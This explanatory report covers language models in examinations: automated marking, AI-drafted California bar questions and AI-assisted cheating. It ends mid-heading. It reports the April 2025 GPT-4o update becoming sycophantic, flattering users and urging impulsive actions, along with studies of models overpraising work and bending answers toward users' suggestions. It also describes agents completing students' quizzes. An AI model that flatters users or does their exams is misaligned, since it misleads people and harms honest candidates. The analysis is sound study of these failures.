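# Language models in examinations: unintended effects, malfunctions and what testing can catch

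## What can go wrong when a language model is used in an examination

In May 2025 the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) used software to mark more than 55,000 school writing tests. Experienced human markers then checked the answers that scored near the pass mark, which made up more than a third of the total.

The software brought the results out 3.5 weeks faster, and New Zealand kept using automated marking in 2026. The program was of a type older than OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and much of today's marking software is of that older type. Since ChatGPT's release, exam bodies, schools and software companies have also begun to try language models for marking and other parts of an exam.

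### Language models and where they meet an exam

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Morley and Walland (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, compare the training to the automatic turning of dials. The program makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the true value and adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the next prediction is a little better. A large model has billions of these numbers, and no engineer sets them by hand. Such models are often called black boxes because the developers can look at every number and still be unable to explain why one essay got 14 marks and another 16. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much, because its explanation is also predicted text and may be believable but wrong.

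Developers usually train the model further on human preferences, which makes it more likely to write the kind of answer that people rated highly.

A general-purpose model is a language model that its developers built for many tasks and did not design or test for one particular exam. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, has powered a chatbot, a language-learning app and a school tutor. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exam regulator Ofqual, Williamson contrasts these models with earlier systems, which engineers built from chosen data for one purpose. General-purpose models appeal to exam boards because boards rarely set the same question twice and would otherwise need marked answers to each new question before they could train a system.

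Language models can be used at four points in an exam. Question writers can use them to draft questions, reading passages and wrong options for multiple choice; NZQA plans to pilot AI as part of an exam development team. Candidates can use them for help, with or without permission. Schools and exam bodies can run detectors, some of which use language models, to flag work that looks machine-written. Examiners can use them to mark answers. South Korea's National Education Commission is considering AI marking for essay answers in the national university entrance exam (Jung, 2026, *Korea considers using AI to grade CSAT essay answers*). Schools there are already testing a tool called Chaeum AI, which proposes a score with reasons that the teacher can accept or change. According to The Korea Times' *AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan* (2026), 66 schools used it in 2025 and more than 130 are testing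 it this year.

Judging any of these uses requires a few terms from the theory of testing. A high-stakes exam is one whose result decides something important, such as whether someone can work as a nurse. The construct is the knowledge or skill that the exam's makers mean to measure. In a history exam, the construct is the ability to argue from evidence, and handwriting is not part of it. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports using a mark as a measure of the construct for a stated purpose. A mathematics test full of long English sentences has poor validity for placing new immigrants in mathematics classes, because it also measures their English.

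Williamson gives the definition of reliability from classical test theory, which is the ratio of true-score variance to observed-score variance. If the marks in an exam have a variance of 100, and real differences between the candidates account for 80 of it, the reliability is 0.8 and the remaining fifth of the variance is noise. Fairness requires every marker to apply the criteria in the same way to every candidate, so that two equally good essays get the same mark even if only one writer grew up speaking English. Reliability, fairness and measuring the right thing do not guarantee one another. For example, a program that counted words would give an essay the same mark every time but would still measure the wrong thing.

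### Three kinds of marking by computer

Rule-based marking applies fixed rules and answer keys, without machine learning. Williamson gives the example of a question whose one-word answer is "oxygen". An examiner first decides which misspellings to accept and whether to accept the chemical symbol. The program then gives a mark only to answers that match.

A trained scoring engine is software that predicts the mark a person would give an answer. Developers fit it to answers that people have already marked. Some engines calculate features that the designers chose, such as a measure of vocabulary, and combine them using a formula that an expert can follow. Others use a neural network that finds its own features, which may mean nothing to a human reader. Including the length of an answer as a feature can bring the engine's marks closer to human marks, although length is not part of what the examination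 is meant to measure.

In generative marking, a language model gets the answer and the mark scheme (the written criteria for giving marks) in its instructions and writes out a mark. It has not been trained on marked answers to that question, though the instructions may include a few examples.

| Kind of marking | Where human judgement comes in | Same answer, same mark every time? | Examples of use |
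|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based marking | The rules and answer key | Yes | One-word and closed questions |
| Trained scoring engine | The human-marked answers behind it | Yes for older designs; not necessarily for those that adapt a language model | GRE, TOEFL, New Zealand's writing test |
| Generative marking | The mark scheme and instructions | Not necessarily | Commercial products, research studies |

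The GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and TOEFL, a test of English, use long-established scoring engines. ETS, which runs both, has used AI in scoring since the early 2000s. Depending on the test, it uses human markers, AI or both. Generative marking is newer, but Questionmark, an assessment software company, already sells marking built on publicly available language models. An exam board in England could not let any of these systems decide a mark alone, because Ofqual does not accept AI as the sole marker.

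These labels are hard to apply in practice. When asked about its marking program, NZQA said that it was "different to a large language model such as ChatGPT" and had been trained on human scores from three earlier rounds of the test. The in-house model that NZQA used in May 2026 is harder to classify. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), an outside technical review, describes a core called DeBERTa, a relative of Google's BERT. Specialists often count BERT as a language model too, although it is usually used to classify text rather than write it. Around that core, language models that do write text screen answers for safety concerns and explain the scores. Avant Assessment (2026), a company that tests language skills, adapts a large language model by training it on hundreds of thousands of human-rated answers. Both systems are still trained scoring engines, because their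 marks come from a fit to human marking. Knowing that the software contains a language model therefore helps little in classifying it, and the more useful question is how it produces the marks.

### Why a general system has effects nobody intended

Developers cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they reward the model for something they can measure, such as which of two answers people prefer. They rely on this measure staying close to what people want, and it often does. When the two differ, training pushes the model to score well on the measure, even if its answers get worse. The same problem occurs in schools when teachers teach to the test.

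Instructions also have gaps. A mark scheme may allow one mark for each valid reason, up to four, without specifying that the same reason worded four ways earns only one mark, or that a note pleading for leniency earns none. Human examiners know this from the classroom, their training and standardisation, the exercise in which they align their marks before live marking starts. Even among people, much is left unsaid. The Korea Times reports that one participant in the Korean trial said teachers needed more detailed discussion to agree on what qualifies as a valid explanation.

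*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early and influential account of this gap under the name of negative side effects. In its example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward does not depend on the vase and going around it takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking that vase, but nobody can list every kind of vase the robot might break. A simple penalty on all change doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot that loses points for every difference from the room's starting state can score higher by stopping other people from moving anything.

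The paper by Amodei and colleagues dealt mainly with systems that learn by reward and act on their surroundings. A marking model does not physically act on its surroundings, but it is still true that an objective that specifies one thing implicitly gives no weight to anything it leaves out. The paper also noted that a system that only makes recommendations to people has less scope for harm than one in direct control. In an exam, this means a marking model has less scope for harm if a teacher reviews its marks than if they go straight onto a certificate.

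"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also lists distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. Its example is a robot that learns to clean offices and is then used on a factory floor. Williamson describes a case in which success on one set of tasks was little guide to performance on the next. A language-type model was good at finding routes through New York, but its performance dropped substantially when researchers introduced detours, and it turned out not to have built a valid map of the city.

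A language model's agreement with human markers can also vary between universities. A team led from the University of Cambridge had versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mark 761 essays by psychology students at three British universities. The models matched the lecturers' marks in 63 per cent of cases at Cambridge and 35 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan, according to 24 Канал's *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною*, a Ukrainian news report on the study. Lecturers at the two universities may mark differently, so the gap may not be due entirely to the models. But a board that had tested the models only at Cambridge would have greatly overestimated their agreement with lecturers at Manchester Metropolitan. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) likewise concludes that such agreement is specific to the model, the instructions and the institution.

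### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. People in the field call this sycophancy. Although it did not involve exams, it is the best-documented case of a general-purpose model acquiring an unwanted habit. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 2 May the company published a longer and unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

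OpenAI trains an update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. In April the company made several changes at once, meant to take better account of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

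Even a fairly small weight on user approval can make training favour flattery. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. With no weight on approval, the candid answer scores higher, 0.9 to 0.7. If approval gets 30 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody asked for this change and the candid answer still scores higher on the main signal.

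The update then went through review. Results on the standard sets of test questions, including those on behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems.

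OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new model, and some of them warned that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had no measurement to weigh against the good results from the user trial. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI was aware of the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials look good.

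This account comes from the company itself, which presents its explanation as an early assessment and does not separate the effect of each change. Even so, the account shows a weakness in the user trial, which measured whether people liked the model after training had rewarded it for being liked. A test that measures the same thing the training rewarded will tend to miss this sort of fault. A marking tool would have the same problem if its maker tuned it on teachers' approval and then tested it by asking teachers whether they approved.

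OpenAI's account does not discuss marking, so it is an inference that flattery would affect marks. *Check My Work?* (2025) provides some evidence for it. In its experiments, language models answered multiple-choice questions while a simulated student suggested an answer. Wrong suggestions made the models do worse in almost every case, and when a model changed its answer, it typically moved to an option the student had mentioned. On one question, a model gave the correct option a probability of 63.7 per cent without a suggestion, and the probability shifted towards wrong options when the student named them. This is a concern for marking because a model used as a marker always sees a suggested answer, the candidate's own.

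*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that excessive praise is common across modern language models, and that a model may disagree with someone and overpraise them in the same reply. A candidate could therefore get a sound mark with a comment that overpraises the work.

Language models vary in how generously they mark. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which AI gave higher marks than humans, as a flattering marker would. But *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026), which uses answers from the exams that pupils in England take at about 16, found that Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were closest to neutral on essays, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest of the models tested. The English part of the benchmark has only eight questions, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.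 Still, a model's manner in conversation seems a poor guide to whether it will mark high or low, and an exam board would have to measure that for the model it plans to use.

### Side effects, malfunctions and two kinds of error

A malfunction is a system's failure to do what its makers built it to do. The marking errors in IELTS, an English test for migrants and students, and in the Massachusetts state tests were malfunctions. An unintended side effect is a result that the designers neither wanted nor planned for, produced by a system that works as built. The flattering ChatGPT fits that description when judged by its training, which raised the rewards it was meant to raise. It looks more like a malfunction when judged by OpenAI's written rules, which discourage sycophancy. The distinction matters mainly for testing, because an engineer can look for a malfunction by comparing the system with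 its specification, but a side effect may not break any written rule.

Texas may have had both marking failures and a side effect from using software to mark its state school tests. Blaze Media's *Texas used AI to grade its statewide test* (2026), a critical article in a partisan outlet, reports that requests for re-marking rose from 2,758 by spring 2024 to 64,489 in 2026. Human markers raised about 13,300 scores and lowered none. Of the recorded errors, 58 per cent came from the software and 42 per cent from people, and both kinds are marking failures. The article attributes the rise in requests partly to parents and pupils losing trust once they knew that a machine was involved, which would be a side effect even if the machine marked well. Families ask for a re-mark when they think a score is too low, so the one in five re-marked scores that rose cannot be used to estimate the error rate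 across all tests. The article also likens the software to ChatGPT, but that is not enough to class it as generative marking.

Marking errors can also be random or systematic. Random errors can raise or lower any candidate's mark, and would differ if the marking were repeated. Systematic errors go in the same direction each time for the same kind of answer or candidate. If an exam has ten questions and each mark carries an independent random error with a typical size (standard deviation) of one mark, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is √10, or about 3.2 marks. But if a marker deducts one mark too many from a certain candidate on every question, that candidate loses ten marks. Averaging the marks of several models reduces only the errors that the models do not share.

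Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who observed that parents and students tolerate random error more readily than bias. In Newton's view, exams exist partly to replace bribery and favouritism as ways of handing out opportunities, so an error that looks like partiality undermines their purpose in a way that bad luck in the marking does not.

Some systematic errors are easier to correct than others. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) attributes most of the systematic bias it found to differences in strictness. If a model marks every essay three points low, the board can add three points. This kind of error causes problems when the model marks only half the candidates, or when the board sets the pass mark from human marking and forgets the correction. Errors tied to how people write are harder to remove. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language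 Models* (2026), two models marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing, and adding the same number of points to every essay would leave those writers just as far behind.

The Cambridge-led study found that the models gave marks closer to the middle than lecturers did, 24 Канал reports. An essay that a lecturer gave 75 typically got a few points less from the models, and one given 50 got a few points more. If the shift were four points each way, the 75 would become 71 and the 50 would become 54, but the average would still be 62.5, so a check that compared only average marks would not detect the error.

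## Exam questions written or translated by a language model

A faulty question will produce wrong results even if the marking is perfect. In February 2025, candidates for the California bar, the state's licensing exam for lawyers, answered 29 questions that ChatGPT had drafted. Their answers provide an unusually detailed record of how such questions can fail. Interpreting that record requires knowing how exam bodies normally write and check questions.

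### From draft to score

A multiple-choice question has a stem that poses the problem, a key (the option that counts as right) and several distractors (the wrong options). After a writer drafts these, subject experts check the facts, the key and the wording. The exam body then tries the question on candidates, normally without counting their answers, and a statistician looks at who got it right. If the figures are good, the question can count towards the score in a later exam.

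The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which licenses multiple-choice questions to American bar exams, may take up to three years to develop its questions, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026). It uses two independent experts for each of the seven subjects. Only 175 of the 200 questions in its exam count toward the score, and the other 25 are being tried out.

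When exam writers use a language model, they usually use it to draft questions. They enter the topic and the format, and the model writes the stem, the key and the distractors within seconds. An exam body can also have a model translate a finished paper.

Because a model predicts likely text, the wrong options it writes (distractors) tend to be plausible, and an expert may be able to defend the most plausible one. The answer it marks as correct (the key) is also a prediction and can be wrong. For example, a model that learned from older text may write a question about which planet has the most moons and give Jupiter as the key, although astronomers have since found many more moons around Saturn. A model may also give the answer away, for example by making the right option longer and more carefully qualified than the rest. Human writers make all of these mistakes too, but they write questions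 much more slowly, so reviewers have fewer to check.

When translating a question, a model may turn a technical term into a literal phrase that no textbook uses, or garble a name in converting it to another alphabet. Candidates who read the translation then face a harder question than those who read the original.

### Two statistics for judging a question

Once candidates have answered a question, exam bodies judge it mainly by two figures. Difficulty is the share of candidates who got it right, so a high difficulty figure means an easy question. Discrimination is the correlation between getting the question right and the score on the rest of the exam. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when strong candidates do better on the question than weak ones.

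In an invented trial, eight candidates answer ten ordinary questions and two new ones about planets. The answer key gives Jupiter for both new questions, which is correct for "Which planet is the largest?" but wrong for "Which planet has the most moons?" A 1 means that the candidate chose Jupiter and got the mark.

| Candidate | Score on the ten ordinary questions | Largest planet | Most moons |
|---|---|---|---|
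| A | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Half the candidates got the mark on each question, so both have a difficulty of 0.5. The difficulty gives no hint that one of them is faulty, but the discrimination does. Discrimination is the difference between the average score of the candidates who got the mark and the average score of those who did not, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores (here 2.12) and multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the difficulty.

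Largest planet: (7.5 − 4.5) ÷ 2.12 × 0.5 = 0.71

Most moons: (5 − 7) ÷ 2.12 × 0.5 = −0.47

The stronger candidates mostly knew about Saturn and lost the mark for it.

A real trial needs far more than eight people. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n among n candidates, which is 0.35 for eight candidates and 0.016 for 3,900. Even in a large trial, a negative correlation does not reveal its cause, which could be a wrong key, a second defensible answer or wording that misleads people who read closely. Some faults do not affect the figures at all. For example, if every candidate had learned from the same outdated textbook, the moons question would look excellent.

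### Why ChatGPT wrote questions for the California bar

The State Bar of California had long used questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). In 2024 it decided to let candidates take the exam at home, mainly to save money, but the NCBE does not normally allow remote use of its material. So in August 2024, six months before the exam, the State Bar hired Kaplan Exam Services to write new questions.

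The contract called for roughly equal numbers of questions in the seven subjects but did not list the topics within them. It also let Kaplan reuse questions that the State Bar had written for its First-Year Law Students' Exam, which covers contracts, criminal law and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). Kaplan wrote almost no questions in those three subjects. In October the State Bar's staff noticed that the first-year questions left out much of criminal procedure, including the rules on searches and on excluding illegally obtained evidence.

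On 30 October a manager in the admissions office emailed ACS Ventures, the firm that analysed the State Bar's exam statistics, to ask it to write the missing questions. ACS had already drafted 14 questions with AI that autumn for a trial exam. The California State Auditor found that nobody now at the State Bar could identify who had decided to ask ACS for questions. Staff did not tell the executive director, the Committee of Bar Examiners or the Board of Trustees. The ABA Journal reported that the California Supreme Court, which has to approve significant changes to the exam, did not know about the use of AI. The State Bar disclosed the use of AI in a news release in April 2025, about two months after the exam.

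The auditor refers only to public AI tools, but the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* identifies the program as ChatGPT. Staff gave ACS a list of topics and the number of questions they needed for each. ACS wrote matching prompts, ran them through ChatGPT and edited the results into a standard structure. It left it to the State Bar's reviewers to check whether the questions were accurate, free of bias and suitable for a new lawyer.

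### The review and the trial

Panels drawn from 17 law teachers, lawyers and other legal experts read the questions without knowing who had written them. Staff had found many of them through professional contacts and had no written criteria for choosing them. A single general expert then reviewed questions in all seven subjects, where the NCBE would have used 14 specialists.

The State Bar told the court that at least one expert had reviewed every question before the exam. The California State Auditor found that 23 questions had gone into the final paper without the expert's review. Both statements can be true, because the expert read all 200 questions twelve days before the exam. He found 60 that needed small corrections and six that might be legally wrong. The State Bar had already printed the papers and uploaded the questions by then, and it made no changes.

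The trial exam took place on 8 and 9 November with about 4,000 participants. It contained 49 of the new questions, and the State Bar kept the 35 that performed best. The other 165 questions in the February exam had never been tried on candidates. The trial came a week after the deadline for ordering the NCBE's questions instead, so the State Bar could not have returned to its old supplier even if the results had been terrible.

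### How the questions performed

After the exam, ACS analysed all 200 questions. The State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits ISO Petition on February 2025 Bar Exam Scoring* gives the targets as a difficulty between 0.30 and 0.80, a discrimination above 0.10, and at least three options each chosen by 5 per cent or more of candidates. Forty questions had what ACS called performance issues. The California State Auditor (2026) compared the three sources. The remaining rows of the table come from the State Bar's filings.

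| | Drafted with ChatGPT | Written by Kaplan | From the first-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With performance issues | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| With negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Average discrimination | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The gap in performance issues is large, but the gap in removals is much less certain, because with only 29 AI-drafted questions, one fewer removal would have cut the rate from 21 to 17 per cent. The reasons for removal are more informative. The State Bar removed all six AI-drafted questions because weaker candidates had done better on them than stronger ones, which was the reason for nine of the 17 Kaplan removals. It removed four more of Kaplan's questions because its expert suspected legal errors, and another four to bring each subject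 down to the planned number of questions.

The expert thought six questions might be legally wrong. Four were Kaplan's, two were from the first-year exam, and none came from ChatGPT. This is surprising because ChatGPT is known for inventing legal facts, but one man's hurried reading of 200 questions is weak evidence that the others were sound.

Some of the results suggest faults typical of a model. In one criminal law question, 34 per cent chose the key and 50 per cent chose one other option, and the discrimination was −0.15. This would fit a wrong key or a second defensible answer. In another question, 87 per cent chose the key and two of the four options attracted almost nobody. Two more were so easy that 96 per cent got them right.

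Criminal law and procedure accounted for 14 of the 29 AI-drafted questions and eight of the 13 that had issues. Only one of the 15 criminal law questions from the other sources had an issue, so the subject does not seem to be the cause. But ACS was filling gaps in the first-year material, so its questions covered different topics, which may have been harder to test well.

A lack of trials does not explain the difference either, since 11 of the 29 AI-drafted questions had been through the November trial, against 24 of Kaplan's 117 and none from the first-year exam. Editing is a likelier explanation. Kaplan's lawyers reviewed their questions several times before the State Bar saw them, while ACS passed on ChatGPT's drafts with no legal check. The figures therefore compare two ways of producing questions and cannot show how ChatGPT's drafts would have done with Kaplan's editors.

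The State Bar defended the questions, pointing out that the 171 it finally scored had a reliability of 0.89, well above the 0.80 that test makers want. It also said that its targets were goals rather than strict limits, and that a question that is too easy can still help cover the syllabus. Among the scored questions, ChatGPT's had an average discrimination of 0.18, close to the 0.21 for Kaplan's and the 0.19 for those from the first-year exam.

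The reliability figure is a weak defence, because the State Bar calculated it as 0.87 for all 200 questions, including the 17 on which weaker candidates did better than stronger ones. An exam section can evidently contain that many bad questions and still pass the reliability test. The averages are a better argument, but the State Bar calculated them after removing the worst questions. Of the 23 AI-drafted questions that counted towards scores, seven (30 per cent) still had performance issues, compared with 8 per cent for each of the other sources.

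The California State Auditor criticised how the State Bar had introduced AI but did not object to AI itself. ACS drafted questions, ran the panels that reviewed them and then judged how they performed, which at least looked like a conflict of interest. The State Bar's Board must now approve any use of AI to draft bar exam questions.

None of this caused the failures that made the exam notorious. The testing platform, run by Meazure Learning, crashed or froze for about half of the candidates who answered a survey, and many could not copy and paste. To make up for these problems, the State Bar and the court adjusted the scoring, and the pass rate rose from about 36 to about 65 per cent. One of Kaplan's constitutional law questions had a negative discrimination, but a delivery fault seems to have let only a few candidates answer it, so its figures cannot be used to judge how well Kaplan wrote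 it.

### What removing a question repairs

When an exam body removes faulty questions after the exam, nobody loses a mark because of a wrong answer key, and the scores become a little more consistent. In California, removing 29 questions raised reliability from 0.87 to 0.89.

Candidates still lose the time they spent on questions that are later removed from scoring. They had six hours for 200 questions, or 1.8 minutes each, so the 29 removed questions took an average candidate about 52 minutes. Most of that time would have gone on unscored questions anyway, because the State Bar had always meant to leave 25 unscored, as the NCBE does. But a question with two defensible answers can hold up a careful candidate for much longer than 1.8 minutes, leaving less time for the questions that follow, and no later calculation can identify who lost marks this way.

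Removing a question from scoring also takes a mark away from those who answered it correctly, and it leaves fewer questions on that topic. Criminal law had 23 scored questions instead of 25. The State Bar still scored 19 of the 40 questions with performance issues, partly because the exam had to cover every topic.

Finally, a reviewer has to notice the fault. Before the exam, the panels found issues in only 17 of the 29 questions that the State Bar later removed. The expert's first review covered 25 of the 29, and he approved all 25 after making his revisions.

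### India's cancelled papers

On 16 August 2026 India's National Testing Agency (NTA) ordered new exams in English, commerce and sociology for UGC-NET, which determines who is eligible to become an assistant professor or enter a PhD programme. Candidates had taken the original papers in June. According to Mint's *UGC-NET 2026* (2026), an NTA committee had found factual, typographical and translation errors in them, as well as non-standard terms for established concepts and many questions from earlier exams. The agency said the defects were too extensive to fix by dropping questions.

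Whether AI was involved is disputed. Anonymous subject experts told the Times of India that the NTA had used AI extensively to prepare the papers, with too little human checking, according to DNA India. The agency's director general, Abhishek Singh, denied that generative AI had written them. He said that people had reviewed the papers but did not explain in detail how they had missed the errors, Zee News reports. His claim of human review is hard to reconcile with an earlier statement by a senior NTA official, quoted in NDTV's *'Ritzer As Putzer, Ghurye As Ghunye'* (2026), that professors set the papers and the NTA "does not even review them". The allegation also included the use of AI for translation, which Singh's denial, as reported, did not cover.

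The errors do not establish whether a language model wrote or translated the papers. Odd terms and mistakes of grammatical gender could come from careless machine translation or a rushed human translator. The sociologists George Ritzer and G. S. Ghurye appeared as "Putzer" and "Ghunye". A language model would be unlikely to misspell these names, which appear many times in its training data, whereas a typist or a scanning program could easily misread them in handwriting. Somebody may have copied the repeated questions from an old paper without using AI. The Hindustan Times' *NTA to re-conduct UGC-NET for 3 subjects* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of the matter as saying that at least 14 English questions came from the December 2024 exam, while candidates put the number at around 67 out of 150. Unless the NTA discloses how it prepared and translated the papers, the case is poor evidence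 about language models.

### Model-drafted questions that did well

*The interactive reading task* (Attali, Runge, LaFlair and colleagues, 2022) reports more encouraging results from the Duolingo English Test, an online test that many universities accept as proof of English. The researchers had a language model write reading passages and questions about them. After human review, they tried out hundreds of passages and thousands of questions on people taking the practice version of the test, and concluded that the method was workable. They were evaluating their own company's product, and people taking a practice test have little at stake. Reading questions are also easier to check than law questions, because a reviewer can find the answer in the passage, while the answer to a law question depends on law that is not on the page.

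The California trial of November 2024 also produced a result in the model's favour. Of the 14 questions that ACS had drafted with ChatGPT, 11 (79 per cent) were among the 35 best performers, compared with 24 of Kaplan's 35 (69 per cent). The numbers are small, but they gave no sign that ChatGPT's questions would do so much worse in February. Of the 29 ChatGPT questions in the February exam, 18 had not been in the trial. Separate figures for those 18 and the 11 that had been in it would show how much the trial helped.

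Good trial results did not guarantee that a question was correct, however. Two of the questions that had done well in November were among the six that the expert later suspected of legal errors. They belonged to the 23 he had not reviewed beforehand. The State Bar had no time for a review before the trial and decided against one afterwards, because any change to the wording would have made the trial figures worthless. If the expert had reviewed the questions before the trial, the State Bar could have corrected them first and still used the trial figures.

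## AI help during the exam and false accusations of cheating

Even a sound question gives a misleading result if the candidate gets the answer from someone or something else. General-purpose AI assistants have made such help easy to get. They are built to answer whatever a user shows them and usually cannot tell a live exam question from a revision exercise. Candidates who use one during an exam have an advantage over those who cannot or will not. Organisers have responded with retakes, shutdowns and software that looks for machine-written text, and all three have hurt people who did nothing wrong.

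### A homework button on the quiz page

On 2 September 2025 Google released a version of Chrome that showed a "homework help" button on course websites. Pressing it started Google Lens, which read the page and could suggest an answer. Emory University's *What is Google's "Homework Help"?* (2025) explains that Google had relabelled an existing Lens button. The new label appeared when a user was logged in to Chrome with a Google account and the browser detected a course on Canvas, which half of college students in the United States and Canada use. Emory found that the tool seemed to do well on general-knowledge multiple choice and mathematics, and less well on matching and open-ended questions.

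Several instructors showed a Washington Post reporter how a button in Chrome gave answers during quizzes (*Teachers got mad about a cheat button in Chrome*, 2025). Students might have thought it was an approved part of the course. Google said it was testing an easier way to open Lens, which would make the help with quizzes a side effect. One librarian, however, told the paper that changing students' behaviour appeared to be the goal. Google paused the test after the complaints but did not promise to keep the button off. The reporter found no public reports of students cheating with it, so the episode shows that students could have cheated this way but gives little evidence of how many did.

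Schools could do little about the button themselves. They could turn Lens off only for students on school-managed accounts, and D2L (2025), which makes the course software Brightspace, told customers that it cannot control what runs in a browser.

Students can also get help from AI agents, programs that operate websites on a user's behalf. The Indian Express' *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students* describes how an agent can act on an instruction as short as "log in and complete my quiz". Some educators have asked AI companies to make their agents identify themselves on course sites, but Digital Trends' *AI agents are sitting through students' online courses* reports that the companies have resisted, citing privacy and security.

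Candidates' gains from using AI are hard to measure because few cheats come forward. Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, suspects that most of his 86 students used AI on a take-home exam. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that the class averaged 96 per cent, against 65 to 80 per cent in the past, and that many students gave the same roundabout proof as ChatGPT. The supervised final averaged 48.6 per cent, the lowest in the course's history. That drop probably overstates how much AI raised the marks, since the final was a different exam and students who had relied on AI may also have learned less. If Serrano's suspicion is right, the rise of 16 to 31 points over the historical average is a better guess. He voided the take-home exam, so students who had earned high marks honestly lost them too.

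The title of Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Not using AI feels like a disadvantage'* (2025) quotes a Yonsei University student talking about online exams. When many candidates believe this, having an AI assistant available tempts dishonest candidates and also puts pressure on honest ones to use it.

### An entrance exam in Mexico and a licensing exam in South Korea

The National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) held its entrance exam online for the first time in May and June 2026. More than 150,000 people competed for 21,962 places. UNAM had promised that an AI surveillance system would record each applicant's behaviour to support human monitors. *A top Mexican university used AI to prevent exam cheating* (Torres, 2026) reports that UNAM annulled about 3,000 tests shortly before the results were due. The number of perfect scores had tripled compared with previous years.

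The share of applicants scoring 100 out of 120 rose from an average of 3.5 per cent to 16.3 per cent, according to the Russian news site Vek, summarising a report in The Guardian. If that share applies to all 150,000 tests, about 24,000 people got that score, more than there were places.

Nobody has established how much of this was due to language models. Early suspicions included leaked questions as well as AI tools, and the university's investigation found that applicants had used phones, companions and stolen identities. One applicant told CNN that an acquaintance had offered him a program that would solve the test for 2,500 pesos, about 150 US dollars. Territorium Life, the company that ran the exam, said its platform had "operated as planned".

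UNAM then ordered an in-person control exam for about 58,000 applicants, most of whom it had not accused of cheating. One of them, Daniel Fernando García Velázquez, had scored 94 on his fourth attempt, which should have secured him a place in journalism. Term was due to start on 10 August, and he did not know whether he could attend. A retake may well have been the fairest remedy available, because UNAM could not reliably tell from applicants' answers who had cheated.

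The use of AI is much clearer in a case from South Korea. On 15 November 2026 Han Won-seok, the top scorer in that year's tax accountant exam, confessed in a video that he had photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent them to an AI tool and read the answers on a smartphone. He did not name the tool in the published accounts. The Straits Times' *Top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam admits to AI-assisted cheating* (2026) reports that he answered 159 of the 160 first-round questions correctly. He had a perfect score in introductory tax law, where the 16,856 candidates averaged 30.18 out of 100. Candidates had about a minute per question.

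Han's high marks exposed his cheating. Someone with the same equipment who deliberately got a quarter of the questions wrong would probably have passed unnoticed. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top scorer on tax accountant exam admits using AI to cheat*, the finance ministry does not think his confession alone is enough to revoke his qualification, so it plans to suspend his certificate while the authorities verify the facts.

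Exam organisers often have weaker evidence than a confession and cannot tell who cheated. In December 2025, Seoul National University found that about half of the 36 students in an online exam had opened other windows or tabs. The exam platform logged each opening but not what was on the screen, so a student looking at ChatGPT and one looking at a calendar would have left the same record. The professor punished no individual students but invalidated the whole class's results and set a replacement assignment (Kim, 2025, *SNU invalidates final exam scores after discovering evidence of suspected group cheating*).

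### China switches off photo answers

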